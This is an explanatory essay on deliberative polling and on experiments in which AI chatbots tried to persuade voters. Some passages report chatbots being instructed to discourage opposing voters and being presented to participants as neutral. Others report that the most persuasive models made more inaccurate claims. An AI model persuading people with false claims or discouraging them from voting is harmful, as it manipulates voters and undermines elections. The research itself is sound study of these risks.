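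To test this account, the researchers used mediation analysis, which divides an effect into the part that passes through some intermediate step and the part that does not:

total effect = c′ + (a × b)

Here a is the effect of the weekend on, for example, following the campaign, b is the link between following the campaign and voting, and c′ is the weekend's effect on voting through all other routes. If the weekend raised the share of people following the campaign by 10 percentage points, and following it made a person 20 points more likely to vote, this route would raise turnout by 0.10 × 0.20, or 2 points.

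Estimating b is difficult because nobody randomly assigned people to follow the campaign. Suppose a participant's new colleague talks about politics all day, and the participant starts both reading the news and planning to vote. The analysis would wrongly attribute the colleague's influence to the news. The researchers must assume that no such unmeasured influence remains after they adjust for things like age, education and party. They state this assumption, but their data can't confirm it.

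Even if the assumption holds, the analysis explains turnout better than the choice of candidate. In the October survey, attention to the campaign, political confidence and knowledge each accounted for some of the increase in intended voting, but not for the preference for Biden. Only the leftward movement during the weekend helped explain that preference, raising the probability of supporting him by about 2 percentage points overall and 6 among people in the middle. Biden's lead would grow from 3.8 to 28.2 points if about 12 in every 100 voters switched to him from Trump, so most of the gap remains unexplained.

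Fishkin and colleagues ruled out some alternative explanations. Dropout patterns were similar in the two groups, and both rated the government's handling of the COVID-19 pandemic similarly. Still, the participants had given up a weekend to talk about politics in another city, while the control group had filled in forms, and the two groups might have differed in some way that the surveys missed. The evidence that the weekend left people more engaged is fairly good, and stronger than the evidence that it changed whom they voted for and why.

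### Software in place of the moderator

To get around the shortage of moderators, Stanford researchers built a video platform that runs the discussion itself. It mostly plays recorded prompts, runs timers and counts votes. AI transcribes the speech, looks for abuse and tracks which arguments have come up. Stanford HAI's *A Moderator ChatBot for Civic Discourse* (2020) described the platform as a chatbot, but it doesn't converse the way a language model does.

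A participant who wants to speak clicks a button and joins a queue that everyone can see. When her turn comes, the platform switches on her microphone for 45 seconds. Someone else can break in for 15 seconds, usually to report a sound problem or ask what she meant. If nobody speaks for 20 seconds, everyone sees a message inviting them to contribute. A person who has been silent for about three minutes gets a private message, which may contain an argument from the briefing that the group has hardly discussed. The platform withholds some of these nudges at random so researchers can estimate whether they work.

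Anyone who thinks the group has finished with a topic can call a private vote on moving on. The motion passes if more than half of those who respond agree, with at least two votes in favour. If no motion passes, the software moves the group on once it has overrun its allotted time by 20%. At the end, participants propose and rank questions for the expert panel. Unlike some newer AI systems, the platform doesn't draft a common position for them.

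People still do the work that requires judgement. Organisers write the agenda and check the arguments, and experts answer the questions. Staff also help anyone whose microphone fails. In the 2020 version, the software cut a speaker off for a few minutes if it detected abuse and most of the other participants agreed. The current version passes their verdict to a human supervisor, who decides what to do. The software doesn't correct false statements, and neither do human moderators trained in Fishkin's method, so accuracy depends on the briefing, the experts and the other participants.

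Some evidence suggests that little is lost without a human moderator. Researchers in Finland randomly assigned 671 people to meet face to face with a human moderator, on Zoom with a human moderator, or on the Stanford platform without one. Gelauff and colleagues report that opinions shifted similarly in all three conditions. A comparison in Nepal using an audio-only version mostly agreed. The Finnish trial averaged little more than 200 people per condition, so it could easily have missed a difference of 0.1 SD. Gelauff and colleagues also think that much of the mutual understanding at in-person events develops during meals and coffee breaks, which online participants don't share.

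### The climate poll of 2021

In September 2021, the platform hosted its largest event up to then, an American deliberative poll on climate and energy. The analysis covers 962 participants in 104 small groups and a control group of 661. By the end, participants had changed their answers significantly on 66 of 72 policy questions, almost always towards doing more about climate change. On 22 of 27 questions that divided the parties, their answers changed significantly relative to the control group's.

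Republicans changed their views most. Their support for many proposals rose from about 35% to 55% or more, although most remained wary of ending the use of oil and natural gas by 2050. Democrats became more favourable to new nuclear power plants. Participants also became more likely to agree with factual statements about climate change, and those who were initially most sceptical of climate policy changed most. The change in factual beliefs is better evidence of learning than a change in attitudes alone, because factual questions have correct answers. But participants also became more worried about the environment, and we can't tell from the study how much of the influence came from the facts and how much from the worry.

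From the platform's records, Gelauff and colleagues count 1,262 people assigned to at least one discussion room, about 300 more than the analysis includes. Published reports generally leave out people who didn't complete both surveys. If those who disliked the discussions were more likely to drop out, the reported changes would be somewhat too large, as in the chatbot trial on transgender rights.

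The researchers surveyed both groups again in October 2022, shortly before the congressional elections. Taking part had no strong overall effect on which party people wanted in control. But participants who considered climate more important to their vote were much more likely to favour the Democrats, a link that barely existed in the control group. The groups did not differ in this way on crime or democracy, which the poll had not covered. The researchers conclude that deliberation had taught people to connect their policy views to their vote.

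That conclusion goes further than the comparison allows. People rated the importance of climate a year after the weekend, and the weekend may have changed their ratings. A participant who still considers climate unimportant after hours of discussing it is probably a firmer sceptic than someone in the control group who gives the same answer without having thought about it. Comparing people who gave that answer in each group therefore no longer means comparing similar people.

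### Three months after the democratic reform poll

In June 2023, another national sample used the platform to discuss changes to American elections. About three months later, more than 500 participants and a control group answered the questions again. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* follow-up study gives enough figures to calculate how much of the change in participants' answers lasted.

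| Share of participants who | Before | After | Three months later | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would restore the vote to people with felony convictions on release from prison | 50% | 65% | 58% | 0.53 |
| Oppose letting parties challenge voters' eligibility at polling places | 49% | 72% | 59% | 0.43 |
| Would audit a random sample of ballots after each election | 57% | 64% | 64% | 1.00 |
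| Support ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 44% | 53% | 49% | 0.56 |
| Think their own political opinions are worth listening to | 65% | 75% | 74% | 0.90 |

About half of a typical change in this table lasted, and political confidence hardly faded, much as in 2019. However, the Lab describes only those policy changes that were still significant after three months, so the average across all its questions was probably lower. The calculation also does not account for any change in the control group.

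These views may have lasted better than those from Dallas because less time had passed and there was no presidential campaign in between. The subject may also have helped. Many voters have no settled opinion on ranked-choice voting, in which people list candidates in order of preference, and a weekend spent learning how it works gives them new information. In Coppock's experiments, messages that gave people new information had longer-lasting effects.

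### Changed minds and better reasons

These averages don't show how individuals moved. Three people might first rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8. If they end at 4, 5 and 6, they disagree less, but the same person is still the most sceptical. If they end at 6, 5 and 4, the average and spread are the same as in the first case, but the most sceptical person has become the most supportive, and vice versa.

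Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, measured this reshuffling with Kendall's τ, which compares every possible pair of people:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) ÷ all pairs

This gives 1 in the first case and −1 in the second. In two international polls on the Stanford platform, τ was lower among participants than in the control group on 97% and 93% of the questions, so deliberation changed who agreed with whom. Among participants, disagreement grew on some questions and shrank on others. In the control groups, it consistently shrank, simply because people answered the same survey twice. Goyal and colleagues cite a review of 80 earlier papers, in which about half found that deliberation increased polarisation and the rest found that it reduced it.

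Reshuffling could come from careful thought or from confusion, since people who answer at random also change places. Goyal and colleagues used a language model to rate 6,232 statements from the discussions in a third poll, of American students. Groups moved towards the side that members had expressed more support for, and they moved further when speakers gave reasons or examples. Whether a statement added anything new made no comparable difference. The pattern fits the idea that people respond to good arguments, but nobody assigned the arguments at random, and groups that were already inclined to agree may have found it easier to explain why.

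### Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion

A deliberative poll ends with a set of individual opinions, whereas a citizens' assembly has to produce a collective recommendation. Its members usually meet over several weekends and vote. A collective recommendation gives a government something definite to respond to, but having to produce one brings back some of the social pressure that Fishkin's method tries to remove. Assemblies also rarely have a control group, so their effect on members' opinions is hard to measure.

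In 1983 Irish voters added an amendment to the constitution that gave a fetus and a pregnant woman an equal right to life, which ruled out abortion in almost all circumstances. Politicians were reluctant to reopen the question. In 2016 the parliament set up an assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by a Supreme Court judge. A polling company selected the citizens to reflect the population's age, sex, region and social class. Over five weekends they heard from doctors, lawyers, campaigners on both sides and women who had faced the decision of whether to have an abortion.

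In April 2017 the members voted by secret ballot. About 87% wanted to change the constitutional provision, and 64% recommended legalizing abortion without restriction as to reasons, though most of them wanted a time limit. A parliamentary committee then studied the recommendations and backed repeal. In May 2018 the government put repeal to a referendum, and 66.4% of voters supported it.

The assembly's 64% and the referendum's 66.4% were votes on different questions, and many of those who voted for repeal may have wanted a stricter law than the assembly did. The closeness of the two figures therefore doesn't prove that the assembly spoke for the country, although people sometimes cite it as proof. Polls had already found substantial support for reform before the assembly met, so the referendum result doesn't show that the assembly persuaded the public either. It probably had more influence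 on politicians, because it showed them that ordinary citizens could discuss abortion calmly and would go further than most parties had dared to propose.

### The people outside the room

The philosopher Cristina Lafont asks why everyone else should accept what a mini-public decides. Its members resemble the public when they arrive, but less so as they learn more. In Dallas, the share of Republican participants who wanted to admit fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. If Congress had followed the participants' new opinion, it would have overruled a majority of Republican voters who had not heard the discussion, and made them defer to strangers whose only authority came from being chosen by lottery.

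Fishkin replies that a mini-public shows what the whole population would think if everyone had good information and time for discussion. That is a reason for politicians to take the result seriously, but not for other citizens to obey it. He also hopes that press coverage will spread the participants' arguments. But Fishkin and colleagues point out that in earlier deliberative polls, people who received the information without the discussion changed little or not at all.

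Ireland had a better answer, because the assembly only made a recommendation and every voter then had a say. Lafont's objection has much less force against a mini-public that starts a public debate than against one that settles it. Fishkin's more ambitious answer is to let everyone deliberate. He and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman have proposed a national "Deliberation Day" before elections. The automated moderator makes this less far-fetched, because it can replace the 100,000 human moderators that a million participants would need. But somebody still has to persuade people to take part, and the platform had hosted only about 30,000 people by the end of 2025. Its largest event, a 2022 poll for Meta across 32 countries, had 7,863 participants.

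### Volunteers, and researchers who test their own method

Most people refuse such invitations. The Finnish researchers drew a random sample of 30,000 people to find their 671 participants, or about 2%. Organisers can select and weight volunteers to match the population's age, education and even party, but they can't correct for traits they haven't measured, such as willingness to listen to an opponent. Paying people and letting them join from home both help, but online meetings exclude some people, such as those without a quiet room or much confidence with computers.

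Self-selection creates two problems. First, volunteers may differ from the control group, which would bias the estimated effect. A Norwegian poll on the Stanford platform avoided this by giving two sets of volunteers different topics, so that each served as the other's control group. Second, an effect on volunteers may not occur in people who would never volunteer, and no control group can solve that. This second problem matters most for plans to extend deliberation to everybody.

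The researchers also have a stake in the results. Fishkin invented the deliberative poll and co-wrote most of the studies of America in One Room. Gelauff and colleagues built the platform they describe. Lindell and colleagues' Finnish comparison, *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, comes mostly from researchers at Finnish universities, but Fishkin and his Stanford colleague Alice Siu are co-authors. The American studies have some safeguards, since NORC recruited the samples and the data from America in One Room are public. Outsiders can therefore check the data, as Broockman and Kalla checked LaCour's.

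Open data make fraud easier to detect, but they don't stop researchers from emphasising their best results. Fishkin said a 2025 poll of 175 Pennsylvanians proved that the country's divisions were less intractable than they seemed, while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) noted that the discussion took place in "a very controlled environment" unlike anything most voters experience. The large immediate changes are hard to dispute, since they didn't occur in the control groups. Claims about lasting effects on voting depend much more on the choice of analysis, and an independent team should replicate the findings before anyone relies on them.

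### When governments ignore the result

Even a well-run mini-public may not change policy. French President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a climate assembly of 150 citizens "without filter". When the assembly reported in 2020, he rejected three of its proposals, and the government and parliament later weakened others. Members who had given up many weekends were angry.

An elected government is entitled to disagree with 150 people chosen by lot, and Lafont would object if it never did, but it owes them an explanation. When the Irish parliament set up its assembly, it required the government to respond to each recommendation and to give a date for the vote if it accepted one that needed a referendum. A rule like this puts little burden on the government and leaves the final decision with people whom voters can remove. Automated moderation makes the rule more important,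 because it lets an organisation consult thousands of people cheaply without having decided whether it will listen to them.

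## Chatbots compared with campaign advertising

A campaign, unlike the organisers of a deliberative poll, wants to win, so its chatbot would argue only one side. Researchers have compared such chatbots with campaign advertising in two ways. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) measured how chatbots changed voters' preferences in three national elections and compared the results with earlier studies of advertisements. This comparison seems to favour chatbots. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned people to a chatbot or a persuasive video within the same experiment and found no advantage for the chatbot.

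### Eight minutes with a partisan chatbot

Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin and colleagues recruited people through Prolific and CloudResearch Connect, two websites that pay people to take part in studies. The 2,306 participants who finished the study rated their preference from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump), chose the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to their vote, and wrote a few sentences about it. A computer then assigned them at random to a chatbot that argued for Harris or one that argued for Trump. Each participant exchanged three rounds of messages with the chatbot, which took about eight minutes.

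The researchers gave the chatbot each person's rating and comments, and let it search the web before replying. They told it to be polite, stick to facts and tailor its case to the person. Its second goal was to encourage its own candidate's supporters to vote and persuade the other candidate's supporters to stay at home. In one conversation about limiting Supreme Court judges' terms, the pro-Trump chatbot praised Trump's appointments and added that the person's vote might not affect the result.

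Lin and colleagues write that they told the American participants the AI was "neutral and non-judgemental" and explained its real instructions in the debriefing, although Nature Asia (2025) reports that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. People may be less guarded with a neutral source than with an open advocate, so a chatbot bearing a campaign's name might persuade less. The false label also counts against these conversations on the test of freedom from manipulation, however polite they were.

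### How far people moved

In 2025 Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment before the Canadian federal election and the Polish presidential election, this time only about policy.

| Election | Participants | Gap in preference between the two chatbots' groups, out of 100 | 95% confidence interval | Gap in stated vote, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 | 2.0 to 3.7 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
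| Canada | 766 | 10.0 | 7.5 to 12.6 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, first round | 523 | 9.9 | 6.7 to 13.2 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

The Canadian and Polish rows cover only people who talked to the standard chatbot, because others met altered versions.

None of these experiments had a control group that chatted about something neutral, so the gaps measure how far apart people ended up after talking to rival chatbots. A single chatbot had roughly half that effect. In Canada, for example, people moved 4.6 points towards Mark Carney after talking to the chatbot that supported him, and 5.2 points towards Pierre Poilievre after talking to the one that supported Poilievre. If two campaigns used equally persuasive chatbots on the same voters, much of the effect would cancel out.

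Most of the movement came from people who initially opposed the chatbot's candidate. In the American regression, the gap was about 3.7 points among firm Trump supporters and 2.1 among firm Harris supporters. Firm Trump supporters had little room to move further towards Trump, so most of the 3.7 points was probably movement towards Harris. In Canada and Poland, about 10% of people who had not planned to vote for the chatbot's candidate said afterwards that they would.

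After talking to their own side's chatbot, American supporters rated their chance of voting about 2.5 points higher on a 100-point scale. Attempts to discourage the other side's supporters from voting had no detectable effect. This is reassuring, although at least half of the sample had already said they were certain to vote.

*Nature* published the peer reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the manuscript's title at the time, along with the researchers' replies to the first round. One referee pointed out that someone whose candidate preference moves from 100 to 98 has made no real concession, because they will vote the same way. The researchers responded with results on stated vote, which a purely symbolic concession should not affect. Another referee objected that they had tested dozens of outcomes without correcting for the false positives this tends to produce. The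 researchers resisted at first because they had preregistered their main outcomes, but the published version includes the correction, and the main effects on candidate preference remain statistically significant by a wide margin.

### The psychedelics measure in Massachusetts

In the week before the US election, Lin and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with 501 people on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise and regulate psychedelic drugs. For people with strong views, this experiment had a proper control group, who talked to a chatbot arguing that cats are better than dogs.

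Among strong opponents, the chatbot that favoured the measure raised support by 14.8 points out of 100 compared with the conversation about cats. There were only 99 strong opponents, so the true effect on them could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 24 points. Among strong supporters, a chatbot arguing against the measure lowered support by 5.6 points. Among people with less extreme views, support differed by 22.7 points between those who talked to the chatbot favouring the measure and those who talked to the one opposing it.

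Participants' views on drug legalisation in general moved less than their views on the measure, and their views on cannabis did not detectably change. This suggests that people responded to arguments about psychedelics rather than becoming more or less tolerant of drugs overall. The pattern also fits Kalla and Broockman's finding that conventional campaigning persuades more people on ballot measures than in general elections.

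### Why the effects were larger in Canada and Poland

Lin and colleagues suggest in their replies to the referees that Americans had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris, that a few more facts made little difference. This is conjecture, since they did not measure how much participants knew. But it is plausible, because Carney had entered electoral politics only months before the Canadian election, and Karol Nawrocki, one of the two main Polish candidates, had never held elected office.

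A difference in design explains a small part of the contrast. Half of the Americans discussed a candidate's personal qualities rather than policy, and those conversations were less persuasive. Among the Americans who discussed policy, the gap between the rival chatbots was about 3.8 points, still well under half of the Canadian and Polish figures.

One referee suspected that the research design mattered more than this, and suggested that people may also be harder to persuade in a polarised two-party system. American participants did start with more extreme ratings. The samples, dates and some of the language models also differed, although the choice of model made no clear difference to persuasion in Canada and Poland. Data from three countries aren't enough to separate these explanations. A better test would compare well-known and little-known candidates within one election.

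### A chatbot without facts

In Canada and Poland, the researchers also told some chatbots not to use facts or evidence. The gap between the rival chatbots fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Because the researchers assigned the instruction at random, this is good evidence that much of the persuasion in the standard conversations came from their content, and not just from people going along with a friendly machine.

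This result is weaker evidence about the effect of facts in particular, because the instruction also banned rationality, critical thinking, counterevidence and "reason-based persuasion strategies", which one referee called "extremely lobotomizing". The chatbots were left mostly with metaphor. One pro-Carney chatbot compared the economy first to a ship in rough water and then to a garden, with Carney as captain and gardener. A chatbot that argued carefully from principle, without statistics, might have done much better. The result is still encouraging for public deliberation, because people responded more to something resembling an argument than to pleasant imagery.

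In Poland, Nawrocki supporters moved 3.3 points away from him after talking to a chatbot that argued for him without using facts. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the chatbot, but they had no neutral control group, so they can't rule out that extreme answers drifted towards the middle, as they usually do.

Two other versions of the Polish chatbot persuaded people about as well as the standard one. One ignored the person's concerns and gave a general case for the candidate. The other received only the goal, with no advice on how to persuade. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, political communication researchers who reviewed the manuscript, had objected that the chatbots were polite and factual because they were instructed to be. But without those instructions, the chatbots used mostly the same methods, though they told fewer stories.

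### Less accurate claims for right-wing candidates

Lin and colleagues had a Perplexity AI model rate the accuracy of the chatbots' messages from 0 to 100. Most messages scored well, but those supporting right-wing candidates scored lower in all three countries. When the chatbots could use facts, the difference was about 22 points in the United States, 6 in Poland and 2 in Canada. In Massachusetts, the chatbots for and against the psychedelics measure were about equally accurate.

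The American difference in accuracy was largest at the start of the conversation. The researchers estimated from a regression that the pro-Trump chatbot's first message scored about 35 points lower than the pro-Harris chatbot's, and its last message about 9 points lower. They also had 12 other language models write opening replies to 400 of the participants, and every model was less accurate when it argued for Trump.

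To check the fact-checking model for political bias, the researchers tested it on 207 news articles that professional fact-checkers had already rated. Its ratings correlated more strongly with the professionals' average (0.79) than the professionals' ratings did with one another (0.62). The researchers also showed 80 of its verdicts on chatbot messages to 801 Democrats and Republicans, whose average response to each verdict leaned toward agreement.

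These checks are useful, but the published examples show that the model sometimes penalised one-sidedness as well as error. It gave 20 out of 100 to a message in favour of Trump's support for school choice, partly because the message left out criticisms of the policy. It labelled a message praising Harris's transparency subjective and heavily biased, and gave it zero. So the ratings don't measure the share of false statements. Some of the 22-point difference may reflect the kind of claims each chatbot made, which makes its size less certain than its direction.

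Nobody has established what causes the difference in accuracy. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary published with the study, suggests that the models contain more information about some positions than others. The pro-Trump chatbot's extra errors did not make it more persuasive, so a campaign could apparently correct them without losing much persuasiveness.

### What remained after a month

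Lin and colleagues contacted the American participants again more than a month later, and 84% replied. The headline result is that about a third of the effect remained. This figure comes from an unusual calculation:

later change = b₀ + b₁ × immediate change + b₂ × starting score

Both changes are measured from the person's rating before the chat, and b₁ is the share of the immediate change that remained later. For candidate preference, b₁ was 0.34. When the researchers assumed that everyone who didn't reply had gone back to their old view, it was 0.25.

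They preferred this method because it detects small lasting effects more often. In their simulations, it found a lasting effect 85% of the time, while directly comparing the two groups at the follow-up found one 41% of the time. But an error in someone's first answer can look like lasting persuasion. Suppose a woman means to answer 70 in the first survey but accidentally drags the slider to 60. If she answers 70 in both later surveys, she appears to have moved 10 points and kept all of them, although the chatbot changed nothing. Including the starting score in the formula reduces this problem but may not remove it.

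The direct comparison has less statistical power but is safer, because it relies only on random assignment. By that measure, 26% of the original gap remained, or about 0.75 points, which is too little to distinguish from zero. Stated votes were no clearer, since the rival groups still differed by 3.0 percentage points in support for Harris but by almost nothing in support for Trump. A small lasting effect is likely, but this experiment doesn't establish it. There was no follow-up in the other places, so nobody knows how much of the larger effects there lasted. The researchers also didn't measure real votes, and they debriefed participants before election day to avoid influencing the result.

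### Setting the results beside earlier advertising studies

Vargiu and Nai put the American effect at 2 to 3 points and write that this is larger than the average effect of political advertising. They cite experiments by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, where the average was about 1.2 points.

That comparison overstates the chatbot's advantage because the advertising experiments had a neutral control group, whereas the 2.9-point gap is between two chatbots arguing for opposing sides. Half of that gap, about 1.4 points, is hardly more than the effect of an advertisement. The chatbots seem to have a somewhat larger effect on stated vote, at roughly 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points each, compared with 0.7 for an advertisement. The two sets of studies also used different questions and samples, in different elections. Watching an advertisement takes about 30 seconds, compared with eight minutes for the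 chat.

Lin and colleagues made a similar concession when a referee objected that people who volunteer to chat with an AI may be unusually open to persuasion. In the revised manuscript, they wrote that the effects were "not that much larger" than those of traditional advertisements, particularly in the US presidential election. They also acknowledged that campaigns would struggle to get their opponents' supporters to talk to a chatbot.

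The Canadian and Polish chatbots each moved people by about 5 points, four times the American advertising figure. But an advertisement for a little-known candidate in Canada or Poland might also move people more than one for Trump or Harris. To find out whether conversation adds anything, researchers need to test chatbots and advertisements on similar people, at the same time and on the same subject.

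### A chatbot against a video

In December 2024, Chen and colleagues compared a chatbot with a video in an experiment with 5,198 people from Prolific. The topic was whether undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Some participants talked to a chatbot running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with instructions based on deep canvassing. Others watched a three-minute video in which a teacher described excellent students who couldn't afford college because of their immigration status. A control group watched an unrelated video.

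| Effect on a five-point scale of support | At once | Five weeks later | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.363 | 0.206 | 0.57 |
| Video | 0.349 | 0.196 | 0.56 |

The two treatments were almost equally persuasive, and their effects faded at almost the same rate. This is evidence against the idea that putting their own thoughts into words makes people hold a new view for longer. However, the typical participant typed only about 100 words, which may not have required much thought. It made no difference whether the chatbot introduced itself as an AI or pretended to be human.

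Chen and colleagues had picked this video because it had worked unusually well in earlier research, and it was much longer than a normal advertisement. They therefore ran a second experiment with 5,267 people, using real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds and a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The topics were immigrants' tuition fees, transgender people's use of public toilets, and the minimum wage, with a conservative argument against raising it. The chatbot still had no advantage. The advertisements were slightly more persuasive, by 0.059 points on the five-point scale, and the share of people who ended up in support was practically the same.

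Other evidence on conversation is mixed. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive nor personally tailored AI messages clearly outperformed a generic one, but a much larger experiment led by Kobi Hackenburg found conversation more persuasive than written messages. Both of Chen and colleagues' models are now old, and their chatbots focused more on rapport than evidence, so a newer chatbot that argued mainly from facts might beat the same videos. Still, direct comparison with video suggests that an advertisement on a policy issue can change opinion as much as a chatbot can, provided that people watch it.

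### The cost of a persuaded voter

Outside a survey, a campaign has to pay for people's attention. Chen and colleagues spent $199.74 on Facebook and Instagram advertisements inviting people to talk to a chatbot and got 55 conversations, at $3.68 each including the cost of running the model. Offering a $1 reward reduced the cost to $2.64 per conversation. On Prolific, a conversation cost about $2.39. Assuming that each conversation would have the same lasting effect as in the survey, about 5 percentage points, they estimated a cost per persuaded voter of between $48 ($2.39/0.05) and $74 ($3.68/0.05).

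For video they used a YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip, at 5 cents a view. They assumed that only 1% of its survey effect would carry over to real life, which gives $0.05/(0.05 × 0.01) = $100 per persuaded voter. That 1% was the lowest guess in their survey of experts, far below the median of 14%. The ranking depends almost entirely on this choice:

| Share of the survey effect that carries over | Video | Chatbot |
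|---|---|---|
| Video 1%, chatbot 100% (Chen and colleagues' assumption) | $100 | $48 to $74 |
| Video 14%, chatbot 100% | $7 | $48 to $74 |
| Both 14% | $7 | about $340 to $530 |

Video is cheaper if it retains more than about 2% of the effect measured in surveys, even if the chatbot retains all of its own. The chatbot's effect should arguably be discounted less than video's, since someone who types a reply must be paying some attention, while a YouTube viewer may not be watching. But it should still be discounted somewhat, because Chen and colleagues noticed that people recruited through social media advertisements were less willing to engage with the chatbot than the paid participants on Prolific.

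Reaching enough people is even harder. Of the 8,253 people who saw the invitation with the $1 reward, 73 (less than 1%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, showing the invitation to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and persuade about 57,000 voters, or 0.04% of those who saw it.

Cheaper AI would hardly change these figures, because running the model cost only about 5 cents of the $3.68. Almost all the rest was spent finding people willing to talk. A company whose chatbot people already use every day would not have that expense.

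## Why conversations with AI persuade, and what happens to accuracy

Chen and colleagues told their chatbots to build rapport, much as a deep canvasser would, and the chatbots did no better than a video. A larger British study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, suggests that this was a poor way to use them. It compared eight ways of arguing and found deep canvassing among the least persuasive. The most persuasive was to supply plenty of facts and evidence. But some of the claims presented as facts were wrong, and the most persuasive chatbots tended to make the most errors.

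The study appeared in *Science* in December 2025 and covered 19 language models and 707 positions on British political issues. The researchers also checked 466,769 factual claims the models made. The experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025, so even the best of these models are now old.

### Conversations and written messages

The study had 42,357 participants, but it is usually described as having 76,977 because many of them took part more than once. Participants rated statements about a policy from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot that argued for one side, and rated the statements again. They could stop after two exchanges without losing any pay, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges, which took nine minutes. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

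In the first experiment, some people read a 200-word message written by GPT-4o instead of talking to it. The researchers surveyed both groups again a month later.

| Effect on attitudes, in points out of 100 | At once | One month later | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o | 8.8 | 3.2 | 0.36 |
| Message written by GPT-4o | 6.1 | 3.0 | 0.50 |

The conversation's immediate effect was nearly 50% larger than the message's. Conversation with GPT-4.5 had a similar advantage in a later experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues correctly conclude that conversation is more persuasive than a fixed message and that its effect lasts, but the follow-up figures in the supplement show that its advantage over the message had almost disappeared after a month. Those estimates are imprecise, so an advantage of up to about two points could remain.

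Even the immediate advantage may come from the amount of material rather than the conversation. Seven chatbot replies contain far more material than a 200-word message, and a longer message might have worked just as well.

### Size, training and personal details

Language models initially trained with more computing power are usually more capable, and many people fear they will also become ever more persuasive. The study found a modest relationship, in which each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with about 1.6 points more persuasion. The smallest model moved people by 1.2 points, while the largest open model (one that anyone can download) moved them by 8.7.

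Larger commercial models were not reliably more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. The researchers would expect a smaller gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. They attribute the difference to post-training, which shapes a language model's behavior after its initial training. OpenAI has not published what it changed.

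The researchers also post-trained models specifically to persuade. Their most successful method used a second AI system, called a reward model, which was trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. If a resident tells the chatbot that closing the high street to cars will ruin the shops, the chatbot drafts at least 12 replies, the reward model scores each one, and the resident sees only the highest-scoring reply. This repeats at every turn.

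The reward model raised Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from 5.9 to 9.0 points, an increase of 51% that put it slightly ahead of the older GPT-4o. It added only about 0.6 points to commercial models, possibly because their drafts are similar, which leaves less to choose from.

In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg says that very small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems", but most of the gain came from a reward model, a version of GPT-4o. Fine-tuning the small model itself to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations raised its effect only to 6.7 points. A group with a laptop could run the small model, but it would also need a reward model that is good at identifying persuasive replies, and the data to train it.

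Personalisation mattered much less. The researchers gave some chatbots the participant's starting opinion and reasons, and in later experiments also details such as age, education and party. This added 0.4 points on average, and no version added more than one point. This agrees with what Lin and colleagues found in Poland.

### Packing a conversation with claims

Each chatbot received one of eight instructions at random. Chatbots told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, while those told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, 27% more. Deep canvassing and appeals to the person's moral values worked less well than the simple instruction to persuade, and storytelling did about as well as that instruction in the first experiment. This study compared stories and facts at random, which the chatbot canvassing trials did not do, but it measured support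 for policies rather than prejudice. Hackenburg and colleagues note that stories and sympathetic listening may work better when they come from a person.

To find out why facts worked, the researchers measured each conversation's information density by counting its checkable claims, such as "Traffic on the high street has fallen by 12% since 2019." The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim went with 0.3 points more persuasion. The researchers estimate that information density accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasion across everything they tested.

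The researchers randomly assigned the chatbots' instructions, so we know that telling a chatbot to use information makes it more persuasive and leads it to make more claims. But they did not randomise the number of claims, so the link between more claims and more persuasion is only a correlation. An instruction to use evidence also changes a reply's length, tone and structure, and any of these could account for some of the added persuasion.

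The results for post-training give a way to check how much the claims explain.

| Change compared with no persuasion training | Persuasion, in points | Claims per conversation | Share of claims rated accurate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, open models | +2.3 | +1.2 | −2.2 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations, open models | +0.3 (could be chance) | +0.4 | +4.9 |
| Reward model, commercial models (third experiment) | +0.8 | +0.3 (borderline) | −0.3 (could be chance) |

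At 0.3 points per claim, the 1.2 extra claims in the first row would add less than 0.4 points, but persuasion rose by 2.3 points. Each claim may count for more in a conversation with few claims. Even so, the reward model probably also selected replies that were better in other ways, and the number of claims is only part of the explanation.

### More claims, more errors

The researchers used one AI model to pick out the claims and another, with access to the web, to rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. They counted any claim rated above 50 as accurate, a generous standard. On a sample of 198 messages, the ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

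By this measure, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the share was lower for some of the most persuasive chatbots. When the newer GPT-4o followed the instruction to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. GPT-4.5 had a similar drop. The newer GPT-4o was also about 13 percentage points less accurate overall than its less persuasive predecessor.

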